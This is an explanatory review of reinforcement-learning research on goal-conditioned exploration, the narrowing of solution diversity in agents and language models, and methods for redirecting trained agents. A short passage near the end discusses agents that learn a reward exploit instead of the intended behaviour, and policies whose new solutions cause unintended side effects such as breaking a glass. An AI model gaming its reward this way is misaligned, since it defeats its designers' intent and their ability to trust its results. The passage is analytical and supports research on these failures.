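Finally, Liu and colleagues tested the agents trained on a single goal by moving the object in the box and peg tasks up to 5 cm along each axis, either at the start of an attempt or partway through. The agents coped well with changes at the start and less well with changes midway. In three of the four tests, they did better than agents trained on a range of goals. Liu and colleagues suggest that the single-goal agents had explored more and so had seen more unusual situations, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

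All five training runs solved the robot tasks, but in different ways. On the bin task, one agent pushed the block against the wall and flicked it over into the other bin, and another picked it up and put it down gently. A third used either method, depending on where the block started.

### Why the single goal works

Liu and colleagues could not explain why the agent explored so well. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) offered an explanation in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. They assume that training makes $\phi(s,a)$ equal to the average of $\psi$ over the states that follow. Maximising the critic's score for the goal is then equivalent to maximising

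$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\psi(s_t)^\top\psi(g)\Big]$$

This is an ordinary return in which the reward at each step is the similarity between the current state and the goal, as measured by the agent's own network. This reward is dense, but nobody wrote it by hand, and it changes as the agent learns.

At the start of training, the network hasn't learned to distinguish states, so every state looks similar to the goal. When the agent searches a region without finding the goal, training makes the states there look less similar to it. Unvisited regions then look most similar to the goal, so the agent goes there next. Once the agent finds the goal, the states along its path come to look more similar to the goal, and the agent starts to repeat that path.

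To test whether this required a neural network, Bastankhah and colleagues built a version for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle that stored a short list of numbers for each state in a table. The similarity of frequently visited states fell before the first success and rose afterwards, as the theory predicts. When they replaced the lists with a separate similarity score for every pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having to describe all states with a few shared numbers. The single-network critic's failure in the earlier experiment is consistent with this, although the two changes aren't identical.

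The best evidence for the theory comes from experiments that changed the similarities directly. When the researchers gave a patch of a four-room maze the same numbers as the goal, the agent kept visiting the patch, often detouring through it on the way to the real goal. When they gave one room the opposite of the goal's numbers, the agent avoided that room during and after training, and found other routes.

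The second result suggests a way to restrict how an agent reaches its goal, which specifying the goal alone doesn't do. It worked in a maze where someone could list all the states to avoid, but it would be harder to apply to an instruction like "don't spill anything". The first result is a reason to be careful about predicting behaviour from the goal. In a related test, the researchers moved the agent's starting point closer to the goal. The agent headed for the nearest region that its network represented as similar to the goal, even when there was a shorter path to the goal itself.

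The theory also helps explain why goal-reaching methods did badly on the converted Cliff Walking task, whose artificial success state had nothing in common with ordinary states. But there is still no guarantee of how much experience the method needs. Bastankhah and colleagues note that, in the worst case, an agent might have to rule out every state before finding the goal.

### Teams of agents

A sparse reward is even less informative for a team, because a single result doesn't show which members contributed to it. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) applied the single-goal method to battles based on the video game StarCraft II. Each unit chose its own actions from what it could observe, and the critic learned which actions led to which results for the whole team. The goal was to reduce the enemy units'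 total health to zero.

They compared the method with IPPO and MAPPO, two versions of PPO for teams, both trained with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. In four of the five types of battle, only the contrastive agents won. In the fifth, they won about three times as often as MAPPO, and IPPO never won.

As in the single-agent experiments, useful behaviour appeared before the first success. In one type of battle, the units first ran away until they hit the edge of the map. They later learned to stand still and shoot, and by 2 million steps they had tried several strategies without winning. Within another 2 million steps they were concentrating their fire on one enemy and retreating between shots, as human players do.

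The usual version of these tasks also gives rewards for damaging enemies, and IPPO and MAPPO often do well with those rewards. The experiment therefore shows how the methods compare without them. The comparison may still slightly favour the contrastive agents, because their goal is a number that falls as enemies take damage. Even a lost battle contains examples of reaching lower enemy health, whereas the other agents get a reward of 0 for any loss. However, Nimonkar and colleagues report that their method isn't very sensitive to how they extract the goal from the observations.

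They also treated single robots as teams. In a simulated four-legged robot, each leg was a separate agent, and all four shared the goal of moving the body to a chosen place. On two of the robot tasks, the team learned faster than a single contrastive agent controlling all the joints, possibly because each agent in the team had fewer combinations of movements to search.

### Much deeper networks

Most reinforcement-learning networks have two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers. Going from 4 layers to as many as 64 increased the time agents spent near their goals by a factor of 2 to 5 in robot-arm tasks, more than 20 in some long mazes and more than 50 with a simulated humanoid.

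Performance often improved in jumps as networks got deeper. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself at the target, and with 16 it walked there upright. In a maze where a wall blocked the direct route, a 64-layer agent collapsed on the ground, but a 256-layer agent learned to vault over the wall, even though the goal specified only a location and not how to get past the wall.

The critic's scores give some idea of what the extra layers contribute. In a maze where the agent had to start by moving away from the goal, a 4-layer critic gave high scores to places close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between. A designer who uses a simple distance reward makes the same mistake. A 64-layer critic gave high scores along the actual route.

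With more than 4 layers, the reward-based method SAC performed the same or worse, with or without HER. The deep contrastive agents beat all the other methods on 8 of 10 tasks. The exceptions were the humanoid mazes, where SAC learned faster at first but the contrastive agents eventually caught up.

Deeper networks might do better because they explore more or because they learn more from the same experience. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues had one network collect all the data while a deep and a shallow network learned from it. When the collector was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. When the collector was shallow, both did badly, so extra layers could not make up for experience the agent never had. In early tests on fixed sets of recorded attempts, where the agent could not explore, they found little benefit from depth, and 4-layer networks often did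 best.

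## Training experiments on how many routes to success an agent learns

An agent trained to maximise return tends to end up with one way of doing a task, even if several would work almost as well. Which one it learns can differ between training runs, as it did for the arms that flicked or carried a block into a bin. An agent with only one way of doing the task has no alternative if a change in conditions makes that way fail.

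### Two routes worth 1.0 and 0.9

Suppose a robot arm can reach a bin by passing a pillar on the left or on the right. The left route earns a return of 1.0, and the right route, which is slightly longer, earns 0.9. If the policy goes left with probability $p$, its expected return is

$$J(p) = 1.0\,p + 0.9\,(1-p) = 0.9 + 0.1\,p$$

Raising $p$ always raises the return, so the best policy goes left every time, even though the route on the right is 90% as good.

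A common remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for acting randomly. The entropy $H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ is zero when the policy always takes the same route and highest when it splits its attempts evenly. If the bonus has weight $\tau$, the agent maximises $J(p) + \tau H(p)$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1.0 - 0.9}{\tau}$$

With a weight of 0.1, the odds are $e$ to 1, or about 73% left and 27% right.

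Now imagine that a box blocks the left route, and an arm that goes left earns nothing. Without any further training, the two agents compare as follows:

| | Plain maximisation | Entropy bonus of weight 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average return before the change | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Average return with the left route blocked | 0 | 0.24 |
| Chance of at least one success in five attempts | 0% | 79% |

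If training resumes, the agent with the bonus has successes to learn from, and its new best policy goes right about 8,100 times for every time it goes left. The plain agent only fails, like an agent with a sparse reward that has never succeeded.

The result depends heavily on the weight, because the odds grow exponentially with the reward gap divided by the weight. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a gap of 0.1 with a weight of 0.001, a common setting for language models, gives odds of about $10^{43}$ to 1. The same formula holds for a KL penalty, which discourages a policy from moving away from a reference policy, if the reference policy is equally likely to take either route. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that either kind of regularisation leaves every action with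 some probability, and concludes that the policy can't collapse. That is true mathematically, but at odds of $10^{43}$ to 1 an agent would in practice never take the less likely route.

A large weight has its own drawback, because the bonus also favours routes that fail. Suppose there are a million ways to fail, each worth 0. With a weight of 0.1, each failure is far less likely than either good route, but together the failures make up 97% of attempts. A language model has many more than a million ways to write a wrong answer.

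Entropy bonuses also usually reward random actions, and an agent can vary its actions without varying its route. An arm that wobbles earns some of the bonus even if it always passes the pillar on the left. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a generative model's policy entropy stayed constant throughout training while its outputs grew more alike.

The form of the policy can also prevent an agent from learning more than one route. Many robot policies draw movements from a single bell curve, which has only one peak. In *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), such a policy hardly moved when it started between opposite goals, because it averaged the two directions. A diffusion policy, which can represent several peaks, went to different goals on different attempts.

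### Why equally good routes also disappear

If both routes are worth 1.0, every split between them has the same expected return. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) explain why training still tends to concentrate on one route. Suppose the arm makes eight attempts, of which four succeed on the left, two succeed on the right and two fail. A standard algorithm reinforces each success equally, so the left route gets twice as much reinforcement as the right. The next eight attempts then include more on the left, and the difference grows. A route with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of such batches, so a rare route seldom gets the reinforcement it needs to recover. In the paper's small simulation, which started with equal probabilities, an arbitrary correct answer became dominant.

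Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the objective itself is to blame. For a simplified policy that chooses directly between outcomes, they show that exact gradient ascent changes the odds of outcomes $i$ and $j$ at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\,a_i - p_j\,a_j$$

where the advantage $a_i$ is the reward for outcome $i$ minus the policy's average reward. An outcome that is already common therefore gets a larger push. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, but this is too strong for ties. Once every attempt succeeds, all the advantages are zero and the push stops, wherever the split happens to be. With returns of 1.0 and 0.9, the objective does favour one route. With equal returns, the choice comes from the training process.

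The agent can also end up taking the worse route. In the example with returns of 1.0 and 0.9, the formula implies that the log-odds shift towards the left-hand route at a rate of $0.2\,p(1-p)$. If the policy initially goes left once in a thousand attempts, this shift starts about 250 times slower than it would from an even split. An agent that discovers the right-hand route first may finish training before it has tried the left-hand one often enough to switch.

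Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by how often its outcome occurs, which would give the two routes 53% and 47% of the attempts. They tested this on a grid with several equally good end points, where an agent trained in the usual way settled mainly on one despite an entropy bonus. With the divided rewards, the agent reached all the end points in the two-dimensional version, and the distance from the intended distribution fell by a factor of nine. In four dimensions, that distance fell by only 29%.

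### Training several distinct solutions

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of whether extra routes help when the environment changes, in *One Solution is Not All You Need*. Their method, SMERL, trains one network to contain several policies:

1. At the start of each episode, the program picks a number $z$, from 1 to 5 in the main experiments, and gives it to the policy as an extra input.
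2. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess $z$ from the states that the agent visits.
3. If the episode's return is close enough to the best known return, the agent also gets a bonus for states that make $z$ easy to guess.

The reward at each step is

$$r_{\text{SMERL}} = r + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[R \ge R^* - \varepsilon]\,\big(\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\big)$$

Here $R$ is the policy's return, $R^*$ is the best return of an ordinary agent, and $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability the discriminator gives to the right number. With five policies, the term in brackets is 0 when the discriminator can only guess at random and $\log 5 \approx 1.6$ when it is certain. The condition stops the agent from making its policies different by doing the task badly. In the main experiments, the tolerance $\varepsilon$ was 10% of the ordinary agent's return, which would be just enough to admit the route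 worth 0.9.

In a simple navigation task, the agent trained with SMERL learned clearly different paths to the goal. The ordinary agent trained with SAC took nearly the same straight path every time, even though SAC has an entropy bonus and the agent also received a number as input in this test.

Kumar and colleagues then trained three simulated robots in an unchanging environment. One had to run to a fixed place, and the other two had to move at a set speed. The researchers tested them by adding obstacles of different heights, pushing on a joint for five time steps, or switching off some of the motors for up to 100 steps. In each new situation, the program tried each of the five policies once, chose the one with the highest return and ran it five more times.

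SMERL was at least as robust as SAC in all nine combinations of robot and change. It also matched or beat a version of SAC with five policies and the same five trials, so the gain didn't come only from having more chances. Performance still fell as the changes became larger, and with the largest ones every method failed on most tests. A method that always gave the diversity bonus did better than SMERL when the walking robot's motors failed, but elsewhere it mostly did about as well or worse. The curves average only three training runs.

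The scores of individual policies show when switching helped. These are returns for the running robot, where numbers closer to zero are better:

| Push on a joint | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1196 | −670 |

Policy 5 was best in training, but policy 1 did best under the medium push, and policy 3, the worst in training, did best under the stronger push. With obstacles, policy 5 was the best for this robot at every height and its score hardly changed, so any advantage there can't have come from switching routes. These scores come from a single training run.

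The theory behind SMERL covers only some changes to the environment. The best behaviour in the new environment must have been nearly the best in the old one, and must produce the same movements in both. A box in one of two similar corridors meets these conditions, but a box that forces a very long detour doesn't.

Later work supports the link between variety and robustness. In *Learning Intractable Multimodal Policies with Reparameterization and Diversity Regularization* (2025), the method with the most varied paths had more chances to get around new obstacles, while SAC did poorly even with a large entropy weight. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) shows that designers can adjust the amount of variety. Its agent started with a policy that produced many routes past several obstacles to a goal. The agent kept a broad set of routes when there was a tight limit on how far training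 could change the policy, but the set narrowed when the limit was loose.

### Narrowing in language models

For a language model, a route is a way of solving a problem. Developers often train these models on problems whose answers a program can check, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training. They gave each model many attempts at every problem and measured coverage, the share of problems it solved at least once.

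The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another experiment, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% as training progressed, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

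Training can raise a model's single-try accuracy while lowering its coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts. For example, a model that solves each of two problems 10% of the time has a single-try accuracy of 10%, but almost always solves both within those attempts. If training raises one success rate to 100% and lowers the other to zero, accuracy rises to 50% and coverage falls to 50%.

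Lucky guesses could inflate coverage in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest problems that each model had solved in one benchmark. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Making the trained model's answers more random improved its coverage slightly, but not to the original model's level. The experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in current frontier models.

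Coverage measures how many problems a model solves, however, so it can stay high even if the model loses most of its routes to solving them. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) measured routes more directly in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*. They wrote puzzles with many correct solutions, such as colouring a graph or planning meals, and programs that recognise which solution a model has given. They calculated the chance that two correct answers to the same puzzle differ. For one small model, this chance fell after training in 14 of 15 comparisons across five kinds of puzzle and three training algorithms. The model solved 73 of 128 Python puzzles in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 after training with one of the algorithms.

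OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, also repeats itself. It answered 128 graph-colouring puzzles eight times each and got all 1,024 answers right, but 95.1% of pairs of answers to the same puzzle were identical. Choosing evenly among the valid colourings would have made about 19% of pairs identical. The test didn't include a version of the model from before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much of the repetition came from that training. Prompt wording also matters, since removing hints about how to solve the algebra puzzles produced more varied solutions.

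### Whether longer or more varied training widens coverage

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, a reply to Yue and colleagues, that falling coverage can hide real gains. During training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem can't improve its coverage, but can still narrow the model's answers.

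In their experiment, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised single-try accuracy on two difficult benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the original model had failed 256 times became solvable, mostly early in training, but more stopped being solvable. Failing a problem 256 times doesn't prove that the original model had no route to the answer, since a model with a true success rate of 1 in 500 would fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time.

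A better test is to change what the model trains on. When Chen and colleagues used only problems where all eight attempts had failed, coverage rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. The model had no successes to copy, so training only made its wrong answers less likely, which left more probability for everything else. A refined version of this method raised coverage on a 2025 mathematics competition from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is only three more of its 30 problems. On the other three benchmarks, coverage stayed within half a percentage point of the original model's, so the main benefit was to prevent a loss of coverage.

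Evidence on longer training is mixed. *Ring-Zero* (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model and found that coverage at 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while single-try accuracy kept rising. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that another 2,000 training steps raised a model's accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. But a separate test used 29 school-level problems that a model answered correctly only after training, and the original model solved all of them within 64 attempts.

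The effect also depends on the task. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) studied models that use tools over several steps and found that the trained model's lead in coverage grew with more attempts. Yet training worked by shifting the model towards the existing strategies that more often led to a correct answer. A model can therefore solve more problems while using fewer strategies.

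Severe narrowing may eventually harm accuracy too. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, found that accuracy dropped abruptly late in training with five common training methods, including two that penalised distance from a reference model. They prevented this by having another model suggest several strategies for each problem, training on all of them and limiting how far any one could get ahead of the others. They theorise that a model can't stay accurate with too few strategies. This can't hold for every training run, because the model in Chen and colleagues' experiment kept its accuracy through 15 more passes while its coverage shrank.

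d'Aliberti and colleagues instead save one example of each distinct solution that the model finds and keep training on all of them equally. This raised both accuracy and variety in their puzzles. They also ran a version of the blocked-route test, by taking away a colour, an ingredient or another option after the model had answered. Starting from four correct answers per puzzle, the method raised the chance that at least one was still valid by 20 percentage points for graph colouring and 10 for meal planning, compared with one standard algorithm. For algebra the gain was only 0.1 points, because the model had found hardly any alternatives to save. The method changes the model in other ways as well, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

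### Variety of goals and variety of routes

Giving an agent many goals doesn't by itself solve the two-route problem. *Learning Actionable Representations with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (2018) describes training that maximises the return for each goal. If the goal is the bin and the left route gives a higher return, the best policy for that goal still always goes left.

But practising other goals can teach the agent the parts of another route. If some training goals are halfway along the right-hand route, the agent has to learn to reach them, and it may also learn to continue from there to the bin. When something blocks the left-hand route, a person could send the arm to a halfway point first and then to the bin. An agent trained only to reach the bin might never have visited that point, and it has no input that a person could use to send it there.

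Experiments with many goals mostly measure which places an agent can reach. *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) trained an agent in a maze with several paths to the same places, and the agent learned to reach every place. It would have earned the same score if it had learned only one path to each. *Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards an agent for using many different goal states, partly because a robot that relies on a few may fail if they become unavailable. For example, this helps a robot that can use two bins when one is removed, but it may not help when there is only one bin and the usual route to it is blocked.

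No published experiment seems to separate variety of goals from variety of routes. To test this directly, researchers could build a maze with two corridors to every destination and train the same algorithm on either one destination or many. They would then count how many corridors each agent uses to reach a given destination, close the one it uses most, and see which agents still arrive.

### Predicting, inspecting and choosing routes

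An agent that has learned only one route to success is easier to predict and inspect, since a few test runs show nearly everything it does under normal conditions. When an agent chooses among several routes at random, tests can miss the rare ones. A route taken 1% of the time has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 test runs.

SMERL avoids part of this trade-off because its policies are numbered. In the navigation task, the same number consistently produced the same path, so a person could test each policy separately and choose one. That requires five inspections instead of one, but they matter because the bonus rewards any recognisably different behaviour with a high enough return. If the reward doesn't depend on what happens to a glass beside the bin, a policy that knocks it over may count as a useful new solution. d'Aliberti and colleagues give a similar warning about their puzzles, where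 a new solution can pass the checking program and still be risky or costly.

An agent that learns only one route may also learn the wrong one. In the video game CoinRun, running to the end of the level and going for the coin earned the same reward in training, so the reward didn't determine which the agent would learn. A route can also be an exploit, a way of scoring well that the designer didn't intend. If the exploit is worth 1.0 and the intended behaviour 0.9, an agent that only maximises reward will keep only the exploit. With an entropy bonus of weight 0.1, the agent would still use the exploit 73% of the time and the intended behaviour the rest of the time.

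## Experiments on redirecting a trained agent

With SMERL, the route number is an input to the policy, so a person can choose among several routes after training. In general, people can redirect a policy only through its inputs unless they change the weights or the environment. Researchers have trained agents with several kinds of input for this purpose.

| Input | Example for the block and the bin | What the user can't change |
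| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | a new position for the block | how the arm gets it there |
| Reward weights | a larger penalty for jerky motion | the list of things the reward measures |
| Regions to avoid | a box around a glass | how long a detour is worth taking |
| Target return | 5 points instead of 10 | the reward function |

Another method, forward-backward representations, converts both goals and rewards into a single kind of input.

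### Why a goal leaves the means open

Suppose two people ask a goal-conditioned arm to put the same block in the same bin, from the same starting position. One wants the arm to stay clear of an open laptop, and the other doesn't mind where it goes. The policy gets identical inputs in both cases, so it must behave the same way for both people, following the route it learned in training.

A more detailed goal helps only with effects that last. If the goal includes "the glass is intact", a plan that breaks the glass fails, because the glass is still broken at the end. But an arm that swings over the laptop and back doesn't change the final state. A lasting record of the route, like inspected(block) in the camera example, would help, but the policy would have to train with goals that include it. The user could also give the arm a series of intermediate goals, but would then have to plan the route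 by hand.

### Reward weights as an input

Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, made the settings of the reward an input to the policy. Their method works as follows:

1. The agent acts with the settings for its main task. The program stores each component of the reward separately, such as progress and control effort.
2. For each stored step in a training batch, the program either keeps the main settings or draws different ones, with equal probability.
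3. It recomputes the reward from the stored components.
4. The learner updates the policy and its value estimates, with the chosen settings as an extra input to both.

Suppose a step has 0.5 units of progress and 0.2 of jerk. If both weights are 1, the reward is $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$. Raising the jerk weight to 4 makes the reward $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$, so the same step changes from a good example to a bad one. This is similar to hindsight relabelling, except that the program replaces the reward instead of the goal.

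One version of the method multiplies each of the main weights by a random factor between 0.25 and 4, which can make a penalty larger or smaller but never turn it into a reward. The other version uses rewards from related tasks for the same body, so an agent learning to run also learns from rewards for standing and walking.

The main aim was to learn the original task faster. On 23 simulated control tasks, final performance was about 10% higher than that of the same algorithm with one fixed reward. The gain was also about 10% on nine tasks with camera images. On four tasks with a simulated dog, an algorithm that already learned all four together needed less than half as much experience with the method added. The extra rewards didn't help a network with 0.3 million parameters, which may have been too small to learn so many value functions.

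Nauman and colleagues then tested whether the inputs could redirect the trained agents. They had a simulated cheetah run at different speeds, a one-legged hopper stand at different heights, and a humanoid walk with different penalties on its actions. The agents averaged 0.58 on these other objectives, compared with 0.26 for agents trained on one fixed reward. A fixed-reward agent has no input for changing its objective, so 0.26 is the score of its usual behaviour under the new rewards.

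Scores fell as the requests moved further from the main task. This is expected because the agent collected all its experience while pursuing that task, and an agent that always tries to run fast records few examples of moving slowly. Practising under the other rewards improved its performance on them but made it worse at the main task for the same amount of experience. The user is also limited to the components that the designer included. If none of them measures the distance to a glass, the user cannot protect the glass by changing the weights.

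### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, went further by training an agent with no reward at all and letting the user supply one afterwards. The method relies on the fact that, for a fixed policy, the value of an action is a weighted sum of rewards:

$$Q_r^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi}(s,a,s')\,r(s')$$

Here $M^{\pi}(s,a,s')$ is the expected number of future visits to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. It depends on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, so an agent can learn it in advance.

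The method approximates these visits with two networks, a forward network $F$ and a backward network $B$:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

The factor $\rho(s')$ is how common $s'$ is in the training data. The vector $z$, a list of perhaps 100 numbers, is an extra input to the policy $\pi_z$, which chooses the action with the highest value of $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. During training, the program draws many values of $z$, and the networks learn to predict which states each resulting policy will visit.

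To give the agent a task, the user averages $r(s)B(s)$ over stored states:

$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[r(s)\,B(s)\big]$$

Putting the approximation for $M$ into the first equation gives

$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top \sum_{s'}\rho(s')\,r(s')\,B(s') = F(s,a,z)^\top z_r.$$

When $z = z_r$, the policy maximises the right-hand side. It therefore always takes the best action according to its own value function, which is the standard condition for an optimal policy.

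A goal is the special case where the reward is 1 at $g$ and 0 everywhere else. The average then has only one term, $\rho(g)B(g)$. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the best policy, so the user can drop $\rho(g)$ and set $z = B(g)$.

Goals in this form can be added and subtracted. With $z = B(g_0) + B(g_1)$, the agent goes to the nearer of two equally good targets. To reach $g$ while avoiding states $s_1, \dots, s_k$, the user sets

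$$z = B(g) - \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{k} B(s_i).$$

The agent will still enter penalized states if the penalty is too small. Suppose the short route to a bin passes a glass at step 1 and arrives at step 3, while a longer route avoids the glass and arrives at step 5. On both routes, the block stays in the bin after it arrives. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the short route is worth $0.9^3/0.1 = 7.29$ and the long one $0.9^5/0.1 = 5.90$. A penalty of $\lambda$ for passing the glass lowers the value of the short route to $7.29 - 0.9\lambda$, so the agent switches to the long route only if $\lambda$ is above 1.54.

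The right coefficient also depends on the training data, because the formula for $z$ above leaves out how common each state is. If the position beside the glass appears half as often in the data as the bin, a coefficient of 1 acts as a penalty of 2.

Touati and Ollivier trained agents in mazes, the video game Ms. Pac-Man and a simulated robot arm, and specified forbidden places only after training. They gave examples of the agents going around these places, but no success rates. They measured success for ordinary goals, and with a long enough vector the method matched goal-conditioned Q-learning on the arm and Q-learning with hindsight relabelling in Ms. Pac-Man.

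#### What gets lost in the vector

A short vector of numbers can't represent every reward. In a four-room maze, an agent using a vector of 25 numbers often stopped right next to its goal, because the networks had blurred neighbouring squares. The same blurring could weaken a penalty on a small area, such as the space around a glass.

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact representation needs at least as many numbers as there are state-action pairs. With any fewer, the value estimates can be arbitrarily wrong for some rewards. The proof doesn't show that anyone would want to use those rewards.

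They also found a training problem. The networks predict where the policy will go, but the policy depends on the networks, so each keeps changing the other's target. In an example with only three states, the method hadn't converged after 100,000 updates. A simplified version predicts where the behaviour in the data leads and then improves on that behaviour once. It converged in the three-state example and had a higher average score than the original in eight of ten benchmark domains, although several differences were small.

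The simplified version was weaker on some goal-reaching tasks. When a robot arm had to move a cube, it scored 3, while a method that learns distances between states scored 30. An agent that only needs to reach goals may therefore do better with a method designed for goals.

### Humanoids that accept rewards, poses and motions

In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) applied forward-backward representations to a simulated human body. Undirected practice rarely produces useful movement in such an unstable body, so they added about 29 hours of motion-capture recordings. A discriminator network learned to distinguish the agent's movements from the recorded ones, and the policy received a bonus for movements that looked like the recordings.

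Meta Motivo is a single policy that a user can direct with a reward, a target pose or a motion to copy. The researchers tested it on 45 rewards and 50 poses. For comparison, they trained a separate agent for each task with TD3, a standard algorithm.

| | Meta Motivo | Larger Meta Motivo | Separate TD3 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return on reward tasks, relative to TD3 | 61% | 72% | 100% |
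| Success rate on poses | 48% | 66% | 98% |

Much of this gap comes from using one network for many tasks. A TD3 agent that was trained to reach any pose and could not take rewards succeeded 44% of the time, about the same as the smaller Meta Motivo. Accepting rewards as well as goals therefore doesn't seem to have lowered Meta Motivo's success rate much here.

The researchers also asked 50 people to compare videos of Meta Motivo and the separate TD3 agents. On the reward tasks, the raters judged that both completed the task about equally often, but Meta Motivo looked more human in 83% of comparisons and TD3 in 4%. On the poses, Meta Motivo looked more human in 69% and TD3 in 6%. Meta Motivo's natural movement came from the recordings used in training, since neither the rewards nor the poses specified it. A user can't swap those recordings for others once training is over.

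#### On a physical robot

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, moved the approach to a real Unitree G1 humanoid. Adding two rewards together made the robot walk backwards with its arms raised. In another test, they prompted it with a standing pose with the arms stretched out. When people dragged the robot to the ground, it stood up and returned to the pose. Specifying only the goal pose helped here, because nobody had to describe how to get up.

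Rewards were less reliable prompts than poses. The program computes $z_r$ from a random sample of stored states, so the same reward can produce a different vector each time. With a reward for raising the arms, this gave the user several movements to choose from. With another reward, a few of the vectors led to very poor performance. The vector for a pose doesn't vary this way, because $B(g)$ is a single calculation.

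Li and colleagues also measured the effect of varying the simulator's physics and limiting the policy to the robot's own sensors, both of which they needed for the real robot. Compared with an idealised version, performance fell by 26% on rewards, 11% on poses and 2% on copying motions. They suggest that the random sampling and the sparseness of many of their rewards contributed to the larger drop on rewards.

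The prompt has no setting for penalties that protect the hardware, such as one for pushing a joint to its limit, because not every restriction should be up to the user. Those penalties were a separate part of training. Changing the prompt can compensate for some changes in the robot. With a 4 kg weight on its torso, the robot lost its balance on one leg and hit something within 5 seconds. After a search for a better prompt vector, it balanced for more than 15 seconds with the same network weights.

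#### The same instruction on different ground

The newest version, *P-BFM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), adds a depth camera. Its backward network receives no information about the ground, so a reward for walking forwards produces the same vector on a flat floor and on stairs. The policy does receive this information and uses it to adjust the height and length of its steps.

The vector alone wasn't precise enough to control where the robot went. The robot slowly drifted off course, or made the right movements but stepped in place in front of an obstacle. The researchers therefore added two inputs, a heading and a horizontal velocity, each with its own reward in training. On 994 motions that the robot hadn't practised, the average heading error was 6.7 degrees with both inputs and 14.6 degrees without the heading input. The robot recovered from pushes in 61% of trials with both inputs,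 and in about 40% when either was missing.

So although the input can in principle represent any reward, the designers still had to decide before training which quantities a user would need to control precisely.

### Regions to avoid as an input

Li and Zitnik (2025), in *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning*, prompted the policy with a goal and any number of regions to avoid, each with a position and a size. Their model, RADT, is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It predicts the next action from the prompt and the attempt so far.

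RADT learns from recordings of random movement, with no reward. The program sets the goals by hindsight relabelling and then makes two copies of each recording. In one, it adds regions that the recorded path missed and labels the copy a success at avoiding them. In the other, it adds regions that the path went through and labels the copy a failure. Both copies contain the same movements, so the model has to learn how the label relates to the regions. When people use the trained model, they always set the label to success.

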